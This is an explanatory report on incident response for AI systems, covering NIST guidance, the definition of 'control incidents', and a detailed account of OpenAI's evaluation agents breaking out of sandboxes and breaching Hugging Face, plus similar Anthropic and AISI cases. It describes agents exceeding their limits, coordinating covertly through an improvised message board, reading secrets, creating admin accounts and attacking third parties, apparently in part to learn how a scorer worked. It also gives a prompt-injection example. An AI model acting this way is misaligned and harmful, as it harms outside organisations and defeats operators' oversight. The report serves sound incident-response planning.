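# Incident response for AI systems as they grow more capable

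## What an AI incident is and what a response plan does

An incident-response plan is a written and rehearsed set of roles, thresholds and steps that an organisation follows when an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits its operators set. Companies that train AI models need such plans, and so do the hospitals, banks and government offices that use the models. Most of the method comes from computer security, which has had such plans for over thirty years.

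The usual reason for writing AI incident response plans now is that crises are expected to become more likely and harder to handle as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) argues that developers will miss some problems before release, and that those problems will carry more risk as models improve. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), focuses on wider use. It argues that because AI technologies have proliferated, prudent planning has to limit the damage to critical services when systems fail. Both arguments are expectations and need testing against what has happened since.

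The claim combines three questions: whether greater capability and wider use make crises more likely, whether they make a crisis harder to handle once it has begun, and what an organisation should plan for as a result. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. A better model might fail less often but do far more damage when it does, which would make the plan more important even as incidents became rarer. A weak system with millions of users might produce a steady stream of small errors that the complaints desk can handle without a crisis plan.

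### The terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's operation, misuse or failure causes harm or breaks the limits set for it. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but foreseeably could have. A crisis is an incident whose severity, speed or spread exceeds what an organisation's ordinary procedures can handle, so the same incident can be a crisis for one organisation and not another. For example, a bank with security staff on duty all night may be able to handle a leak of customer records through its ordinary procedures, while a clinic with one IT contractor may not.

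A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model, and a deployer is one that puts an AI system to use. A developer that runs its own model is both. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code shell.

Suppose a travel company deploys an agent to help its customers with bookings. Four quite different things can go wrong:

- **Malfunction:** the agent tells a customer about a refund rule that does not exist, and the customer cancels a trip and loses the money.
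- **Misuse:** a fraudster asks the agent to write convincing letters demanding payment from hotel guests.
- **Attack on the system:** someone hides an instruction in the text of a hotel's web page, and the agent, on reading the page, sends out a customer's card details. Security specialists call this prompt injection.
- **Uninstructed action:** a customer asks the agent only to look for a cheaper hotel, and it cancels the existing booking and pays for a new one.

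If the bank had blocked that last payment and the old booking had survived, the company would have had a near miss.

These kinds of incident can overlap. McGregor, who directs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harm, sorts events into accidents, security incidents and misuse, but notes that misuse becomes a security matter wherever a model has guardrails. If the travel agent is supposed to refuse to write fraudulent letters, a fraudster who gets one has bypassed a control. The kind of incident also depends on whose incident it is. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, points out that AI's only role in an incident may be to make the attacker more effective. The company under attack then has an ordinary intrusion, while the developer of the attacker's model has a case of misuse, and they need response plans that will have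 little in common.

### The life cycle inherited from computer security

According to Nelson, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, issued its first document on incident response in 1991. Its successor, Special Publication 800-61, appeared in 2004 and has been revised three times. Security teams still largely use the terms of the 2012 version, NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which divides a response into four phases.

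During preparation the organisation sets up and trains a team, buys tools and tries to prevent incidents by choosing controls that match its risks. Some risk always remains, so the team needs a way to detect breaches and work out what they are. It then contains the damage, removes the cause and restores service. During this work the team often returns to detection, for example to look for other machines with the same infection as the one it is cleaning. Afterwards the organisation writes a report on the cause, the cost and the steps that would prevent a repetition, and uses it in the next round of preparation.

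NIST also separated three documents that people tend to lump together as "the plan". The policy defines which events count as incidents and who has what authority. The plan itself is a roadmap for building the response programme, with goals, measures and training requirements. The procedures give the detailed steps. An organisation with only the policy knows who is in charge during an incident, but that person may not know what to do.

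In April 2025 NIST replaced this version. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, tied response to the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general scheme for managing security risk, which has six "functions". Govern covers strategy and policy. Identify means understanding the risks, and Protect means putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover are the response itself. The older phases map onto the functions like this:

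| Phase in the 2012 guide | Functions in the 2025 revision |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Identify (improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (improvement) |

The "Improvement" category within Identify appears in three of the four rows because Nelson and colleagues no longer want teams to save their lessons for a final report. They say teams should often share a lesson as soon as they learn it.

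Nelson and colleagues attribute the change to how incidents have evolved. When NIST wrote the older version, they say, incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a team usually finished responding within a day or two. Now incidents are frequent and far more damaging, and recovery often takes weeks or months because of their breadth and complexity. If that is right, ordinary computing has already been through something like the change that people predict for AI. This is only a precedent, since Nelson and colleagues give no figures for the trend.

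### Harm without an intruder

Under the US statute that NIST follows, a cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. Nelson and colleagues give seven examples, from ransomware to a compromised supplier, and all involve an attacker.

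Three of the travel company's four troubles do not look like that. Nobody broke in when the agent invented a refund rule; the servers ran normally and the security logs would contain nothing unusual. Raunak and Cihon, who both work at NIST, distinguish attacks on AI, where the system is the object, from what they call AI-induced incidents, where it is the subject and its use or failure causes harm although its security is intact. Their examples include criminals getting help with a weapon, a model making things up, and a model encouraging a user's delusions. MeriTalk, reporting on NIST's later plans for its guidance, likewise says that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs and unsafe decisions.

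The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident may already cover an agent that spends a customer's money without permission, even if there was no intruder, because the agent has presumably violated somebody's acceptable-use policy. But this does not help much, because the difficulty lies in carrying out the phases of a response. A security team detects an incident by looking for signs of intrusion and contains it by cutting a machine off from the network. An agent may hold access to several connected services at once, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may leave the rest of the agent's activity untouched. "Eradication" presupposes something foreign to remove, but when a model malfunctions, the faulty part is the product. Investigators would also like to reproduce the fault,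 but a model may give a different output the next time under similar conditions.

Even ordinary attacks strain the older scheme when the target is a model. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued in an abstract that NIST (2026) published for the workshop that every phase needs rethinking for such attacks. In its own report on the event, quoted by MeriTalk, NIST went further and said that traditional life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. "Fracture" seems too strong, because the order of work has survived, even though what people must do at each step has changed a good deal. When US agencies wrote advice on misbehaving agents in October 2026, they arranged it under prepare, detect, respond, recover and report, which is the old sequence with reporting added.

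### How planning for AI incidents began

Even before the current models, analysts had observed that AI tends to fail without an attacker's help. In 2021 In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, and its partner BNH.AI analysed 169 AI incidents dating from 1988 to 2021. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of them were unintentional. The causes included discrimination, user error and "data drift", in which real-world conditions come to differ from the data that a model learned from.

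The data behind that percentage probably under-represent attacks, because the analysts worked from press reports and firms have little reason to tell the press that someone stole their model or tampered with their data. Nearly all of the period they studied also came before AI agents. In-Q-Tel defines an incident as any event in which undesirable or unexpected behaviour causes "immediate or potential harm", which includes many events that others would record as near misses. Two counts of AI incidents may therefore differ only because they use different definitions.

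In-Q-Tel followed up in 2024 with a guidebook for organisations that use AI. Brennen's most practical recommendation is that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use. The plan covers only what happens to the system while people find out why it went wrong, which can take weeks.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote instead for developers, about catastrophic risks. They argued that testing before release would not be enough. Tests miss some dangers, partly because some appear only when a model interacts with real users and other systems. A model can also become more dangerous after release, when people connect it to new tools or find better ways of prompting it. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company relaxes a limit on how often customers may query its model. This makes agents built on the model practical for the first time, and some are used in a campaign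 to destabilise a small country. As part of a four-stage process borrowed from cybersecurity, they proposed deployment corrections, which are changes to a model already in use, ranging from limits on some users to full withdrawal. They acknowledged that these corrections work only while the developer controls access, so a company cannot withdraw a model it has already published for anyone to download.

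The Action Plan of 2025 called for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine in the public and private sectors. It assigned NIST to work with industry on standards, response frameworks and "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that a response team takes to a site. NIST held a workshop on May 14, 2026, to start this work, and more than 400 people took part. In their opening slides, Raunak and Cihon asked whether the existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were any different. They proposed to work separately on attacks against AI and on misuse and malfunction. NIST has since considered dividing a new edition of 800-61 the same way, though MeriTalk found no deadlines in NIST's road map.

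### Control incidents

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies use "SI", for "super intelligence", where others use "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Practices* attributes this to an executive order on official vocabulary, so the term doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

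According to a law firm's account in the National Law Review, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers explicit or implicit measures that set the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. For example, an agent told to search for hotels can breach an implicit limit by making a purchase, even if the operator never wrote that limit down. The definition doesn't require harm, so an agent that leaves its test environment and then does nothing has still caused a control incident. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Each operator still has to decide what counts as "significant", and the severity scoring that the agencies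 also recommend is the natural place to do so.

A control incident is caused by an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery. One event can be both kinds of incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

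"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to act as it did. This excludes the case of the hidden text on the hotel's web page, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction counts as instructed. So does a model with a deliberately installed backdoor. It makes sense to isolate the events in which the agent itself departed from its mandate, because the remedies differ. Keeping hostile text away from the agent or teaching the model to ignore it helps against planted instructions, but not against an agent that oversteps unprompted.

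In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot. He also complains that the agencies wrote for the laboratories, although none of the outside organisations that agents had affected that year was training or evaluating an agent at the time. His company sells security services, and he doesn't mention that the practices include notifying parties whose systems an agent has compromised. The exclusion by itself leaves no gap in the law or in older guidance, since Raunak and Cihon class prompt injection as an attack on AI, and security teams already handle such attacks.

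Classifying an incident by its cause before responding creates a timing problem. When a travel company's agent starts paying for hotels that nobody asked for, the staff on duty may not know for days whether it is obeying text on a web page or acting on its own. A plan that waits for that answer before assigning the incident to a team will lose those days, so the agent's behavior has to trigger the response. Investigators can classify the incident after they have read the logs.

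## One incident from first signal to shutdown: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's staff several times saw their agents doing things the agents should not have been able to do, and each time they had to decide whether to respond. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which threw them out a week before OpenAI's staff contained them on July 20.

The incident is better documented than most. OpenAI's August technical report gives the times of many of the events to the minute. Hugging Face, the victim, published its account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI risk, covers the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's response. The main source on what OpenAI's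 staff knew and decided is therefore OpenAI itself, and almost the only check on its account is what insiders have told reporters.

The break-in grew out of an evaluation called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. To measure the models' full ability, it also turned off some of the safeguards its products have. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. Over the summer, the agents got past the technical barriers around them several times.

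### Signals in May and June

The trouble began in training, before the evaluation. On May 12 an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a request for the file in an internal service that supplied software packages to many agents, in case another agent had a copy. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and they came to use the service as a message board, though nobody at OpenAI had set it up as one.

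By May 26, agents also had internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI says that around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of the disallowed access. It doesn't say which team, or whom that team told. This was arguably already a control incident under the US agencies' later definition.

An even earlier sign became public only in September, in a Reuters story that The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that on May 13 OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought it looked like an attempt to map the network, and found no sign that it led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed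 the May 13 event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity. Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching it in May could have prevented the attack in July. He may be right, but someone would also have had to act on it, since a team at OpenAI did catch something in late May and the attack still happened.

Leaving the message board in place probably helped to produce agents that were readier to look for other security holes, an effect that a security team used to ordinary networks might not expect. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs events from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, says that training for the persistent research model began on June 11. The message board and the route to the internet were both still there. Training rewards whatever helps a model complete its tasks, and OpenAI later found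 that using improvised channels had sometimes helped. In one of the training runs behind the model, serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply as the run went on.

On Saturday, June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a sweep of its research network, the sort of probing that often comes before an attack. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

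OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but an alert about hacking may have looked like expected behaviour, since ExploitGym is designed to make agents hack. A security team can normally close a case once it learns that the suspicious traffic comes from its own authorised test. When the test involves AI agents, the team still has to check whether the agents have stayed inside it.

### A clean-up and a restart

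Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the package service and brought it down. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 they had rebuilt the service, removed the login credential that many of the agents had shared and blocked the routes the agents had used. They had also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

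By the standards of an ordinary security response, this was quick and fairly thorough. But the responders had treated the package service as the problem, when the larger problem was the agents that had taken it over. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. The responders to the June 27 alert had identified the board eight days earlier, but that information did not reach the people who could have kept the evaluations switched off.

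After responders removed what the earlier agents had left behind, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7 with more agents of the same kind. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again.

### The break-in

On the evening of July 8, an agent set up a new message board, and more than 50 agents joined it within a few hours. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these experiments and intended each to work alone. By METR's count, roughly 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

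Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Fortune (2026) says the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI says much the same. METR gives a slightly different explanation, in which the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers but believed the automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained them legitimately. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

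The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, and ran their own commands there that afternoon. They went from one compromised worker, a program that processes uploaded datasets, to administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. By the end they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the IT company noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, gives a total of about 17,600 recorded actions from July 9 to 13, 44% of them on that Saturday.

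According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools reacted during the attack, but the company did not escalate the alerts or connect them soon enough. Its staff cut off network access on July 13, and the agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC, about 58 hours after they first extracted data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, reported the attack to law enforcement, and analysed the logs with an AI model on its own servers. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal would page someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not happen on the weekend of the attack. SANS, a security training organisation, says that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not distinguish scattered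 benchmark code from real malicious software.

Many of the attacking agents had stopped early on July 12, when their runs ended, before OpenAI had noticed the attack. METR could not find out why so many runs ended together.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16. It said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack and that it did not know which model they ran on. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's responders had dealt with agents that had taken over an internal service, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there yet wondered whether its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

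Accounts of this contact differ. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, another Reuters story, cites Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people as saying the companies first communicated about the hack on or around July 20. Both accounts can be true if Wolf did not count a customer's routine inquiry. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

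At 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity in the research environment. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created a new administrator account. Some of the agents active that day ran on a third unreleased model, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. These agents regained control of the package service using material that earlier agents had left there. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent completed the task OpenAI had assigned it.

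Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected this with Hugging Face. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and on July 20 they contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its response. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the same outside storage account. OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible for the attack. Each company had held part of the evidence, although it's unclear when Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's name in its part.

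### Containment and shutdown

In the first hours of July 20, the responders terminated six pods (small groups of running programs) that the agents had created. They disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had made for themselves. During the day, they blocked ExploitGym from running at all, cut off the research environment's outbound network traffic, and removed the package service from that environment. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

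Shutting down the models took longer:

- By July 23 staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights, the files that make up the trained models.
- On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model itself and of models derived from it.
- On July 29 staff found another saved version from the same family that was still running with little traffic, and shut it down.

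The report of July 23 was therefore wrong about at least one copy, which ran for nine days after containment. That copy did no known harm. Still, anyone who orders a model shut down needs a complete list of where it is running, and OpenAI evidently did not have one.

The full extent of the agents' activity took even longer to establish. Outsiders have since attributed further incidents to OpenAI's agents, including activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a public store of software packages. The Straits Times cites two people who say OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' role in the RubyGems case only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, discovered it.

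### The intervals

Counting back from July 20, the day on which OpenAI says it began initial containment, gives these figures:

| Starting point | Days until July 20 |
|---|---|
| An internal team sees agents' messages and disallowed internet access (about May 26) | 55 |
| Security alert, after which the run continues (June 27) | 23 |
| Responders find the package service compromised (July 5) | 15 |
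| Agents reach the internet again (July 8) | 12 |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack (July 16) | 4 |
| Alert that leads to the shutdown (July 19) | 1 |

Each figure could be off by a day or so, because OpenAI gives only an approximate date for the May observation and its responders were already stopping runs on the evening of July 19.

Detection time, the usual measure of such delays, runs from the start of an incident to the moment when the responsible people recognise it. It is hard to determine here. Somebody at OpenAI saw the behaviour in May, almost as soon as agents reached the internet, so most of the 55 days passed after detection in the everyday sense, without the observation reaching anyone who would act on it. For most of the 12 days from July 8, there was nothing to pass on, since OpenAI records no alert between the agents' return to the internet and July 19. Better monitoring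 would have shortened the 12 days, but it would have done little to shorten the 55 unless somebody had also had the duty to respond.

A little over three days passed between OpenAI's agents regaining internet access and their first theft of data from Hugging Face. That is enough time for people to stop an evaluation if they know they should. Hugging Face's staff had under 13 hours, from a Saturday afternoon to early Sunday morning, to recognise the intrusion and cut it off. People tend to compare 12 days for OpenAI with under 13 hours for the agents, which makes human response look hopeless because it leaves out the longer window OpenAI had. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed, which examines the agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own tool with hindsight, and METR did not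 check OpenAI's report.

### What capability explains

Some of what happened depended on how capable the agents were. They found previously unknown vulnerabilities, divided work among hundreds of participants and shared each discovery with the rest. OpenAI calls it the first known case of an automated collective of agents attacking without authorisation. Hugging Face was more measured. It thought that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, and that the agents differed mainly in speed (Willison, 2026). It concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

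The way OpenAI trained and set up its agents seems to have mattered a great deal, in addition to their raw ability. The research model, which drove most of the attack, was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to reason for longer. In tests after the incident, the instructions and software that accompany ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. These are OpenAI's own experiments, and some are preliminary.

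The rest is ordinary organisational failure. Observations in May and June did not reach the people responsible for incidents. Many agents shared one credential to one service, although OpenAI meant them to be isolated from each other. The company resumed its evaluations before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing. It ran a benchmark whose creators had warned that some of the tasks might be impossible. It had also focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning more on internal coding work than on research runs.

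Hugging Face had weaknesses of the same kind. The agents made one of their biggest advances through a single shared account that somebody had mistakenly given full rights over several clusters. noze argues that mistakes like this, which many companies make, contributed more to the incident's severity than the previously unknown vulnerabilities did.

Most security critics see the case this way. A commentary from the research firm Forrester, with "facepalm" in its title, describes models that escaped containment during an authorised evaluation and breached another company. In the Reuters story, Marley Smith of the World Ethical Data Foundation asked whether OpenAI had left the agent unattended or had noticed but not known how to contain it, and found both possibilities alarming. OpenAI calls the incident unprecedented and attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely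 impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled other agents.

Forrester agrees that the incident was unprecedented, and the outcome does seem to have been. "Rare and unexpected" is harder to accept, because OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence and more than a fifth of the benchmark had never been solved. Agents had also been leaving each other messages since May, and one of OpenAI's teams had seen them do it.

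The break-in at Hugging Face needed both the agents' ability and OpenAI's missed decisions. If the agents had been weaker, the ignored alert of June 27 would probably have led to an outage and a tedious clean-up that nobody outside OpenAI heard about. If OpenAI had stopped the run that day and kept it stopped until somebody understood the message board, the break-in probably wouldn't have happened. OpenAI's mistakes were common ones, but its agents' ability meant that they harmed another company. This supports the view that incident response becomes more important as models improve, at least for agents that can attack other systems, though one incident can't show how often such things will happen.

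### OpenAI's new response process

OpenAI drew a similar lesson about its organisation. It says in its report that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take specialists from several teams. A security responder could see a compromised server on July 5, but seeing what a message board among isolated agents implied might take an alignment researcher, who studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intend.

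The company already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It is now adding a protocol for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and centralising the process. The protocol has four parts:

- **Triggers:** a severity scale will define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level requires. The behaviours include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.
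- **Escalation:** alerts from monitoring systems and reports from employees will go through one route to the right people.
- **Membership:** the plan will name the teams that must take part in a response.
- **Decision rights:** the plan will make clear who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, arrange for affected parties to be told and approve a restart.

OpenAI has also set time limits for the monitors that examine agents' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears, and it pages people at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

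These changes address the decisions that mattered in the summer's incident. On June 27 the responders had found unauthorised coordination between agents, which is one of the listed triggers, and they could not have called the alert false. The default would have been to pause, and continuing would have required a reason. On July 7 a named person would have had to approve the restart. Much depends on details that OpenAI has not published, such as how it defines the severity levels. The 30-minute rule also applies to alerts from the new monitors, whereas the June 27 alert came from a conventional security tool, so the protocol will have to treat both kinds of alert alike to prevent a repetition.

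When OpenAI published the plan in August, it had already expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning. It was still developing the severity scale, the tools for halting evaluations across the company, and a way to end a run automatically when nobody answers the page.

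## Whether incidents become more likely as AI improves and spreads

The number of AI incidents the public hears about in a year depends on how many times people run AI systems, how often a run goes wrong, and what share of the failures somebody notices and reports. People who say that incidents become more likely as AI improves and spreads are talking about the first two factors, but a public count also depends on the third.

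The total number of incidents can rise even as each run becomes less risky. In a hypothetical example, companies run agents a million times in one year, and 10 runs in every 100,000 end in an incident, for a total of 100 incidents. The next year's agents are better and the rate halves to 5 in 100,000, but companies run them ten million times, so the total rises to 500. To keep the total at 100, the rate would have had to fall to 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the first year's rate.

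Now suppose one in five of the first year's 100 incidents becomes public, so newspapers know of 20. If that share stays the same, they know of 100 of the second year's 500 incidents. If scrutiny doubles the share, they know of 200, and AI seems to have become ten times as dangerous. If companies become secretive and only 4% of incidents become public, newspapers know of 20 again, and AI seems no more dangerous than before.

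People choosing between two models need the incident rate per run, while those deciding how many staff to have on call need the total number of incidents, including those the news never reports.

### Counts taken from the news

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents depend largely on journalism. Contributors and editors add reports to the AI Incident Database, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on the database, reported 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

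Nobody can calculate incidents per use from that increase, because the database doesn't record how often people used the systems. If AI use grew by more than 56% in 2024, which is quite possible, reported incidents per use fell. Press attention also affects the count. Reporters are more likely to cover a fatal crash than a wrong invoice, and after one widely covered failure, editors will run stories about similar ones that they would have ignored before.

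METR had better access to information than the press for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered February 16 to March 16. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they use and monitor them, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now. The newsletter gives the report's total as 44 incidents, including cases of agents cheating and overreaching. In a later progress report, METR (2026) rated incidents on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and what it did to avoid detection.

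These 44 cases show that such behaviour was happening inside the leading companies before the summer's break-ins became public. They don't give a rate either, and without the total number of runs it is unclear whether 44 is high or low.

### The disclosures of 2026

Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Two independent testers added further cases on August 4, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in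 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) notes that Australia's prime minister confirmed the same month that an OpenAI agent had got into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

Anyone following the news would have seen nothing of this kind in the first half of the year and then a rush. The dates on which the events took place look different:

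| Incident | When it happened | When the operator recognised it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | January | August | Staff were gathering transcripts for METR |
| Three other Anthropic models | From April | July 24 | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July | July 20 | A security alert, then an exchange with the victim |
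| AISI's evaluation | July 25–28 | July 28 | An alert about unusual data transfers |

At least part of the rush therefore came from people noticing a larger share of incidents. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have looked. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

Searches that find no incidents seldom make the news, but they are as necessary for calculating an incident rate as searches that find some. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) said at the end of August that it had no evidence of any agent hacking a third party.

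### A rate from 141,006 runs

Anthropic's July review is unusual in giving the total number of runs examined as well as the number of incidents. The company examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, because four of the runs attacked the same company. The figure of six sometimes cited from this review is the number of runs.

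Six bad runs in 141,006 is a rate of about 4.3 per 100,000. If bad runs occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the exact 95% confidence interval for a count of six is 2.2 to 13.1. This corresponds to 1.6 to 9.3 bad runs per 100,000.

The runs were clearly not independent. The four that hit one company all came from the same evaluation, whose fictional target happened to share a name with a real business, and all four had the same internet connection, which should not have been there. Whatever sent one run to the wrong company was likely to send the next one there too. Counting the three incidents instead of the individual runs gives a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.2.

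Even three may be too many to treat as independent, because all the incidents arose in environments that one outside partner had built and where internet access was left open by mistake. If we count that mistake as the event, there was only one. The interval for a count of one runs from 0.03 to 5.6, a factor of more than 200, so the review gives little information about how often such mistakes happen.

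In August, Anthropic found that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the January incident. That brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. Dividing seven by 141,006 would give the wrong rate, because the seventh run was not among the 141,006 first reviewed.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments and the logs of subordinate agents. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Seven in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the first figure. The rate fell because the search was wider, not because the model had become safer. Most of the added transcripts presumably gave it neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anybody.

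Planning is better based on the incident rate among runs where an agent has a hard task, tools that could do harm and a way to reach outsiders. This rate can be much higher than the rate across all runs.

### Different models in the same test

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, or 8%. AISI catalogued 19 such actions. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

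The models differed a great deal. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in the same run. The figures by run are:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 |

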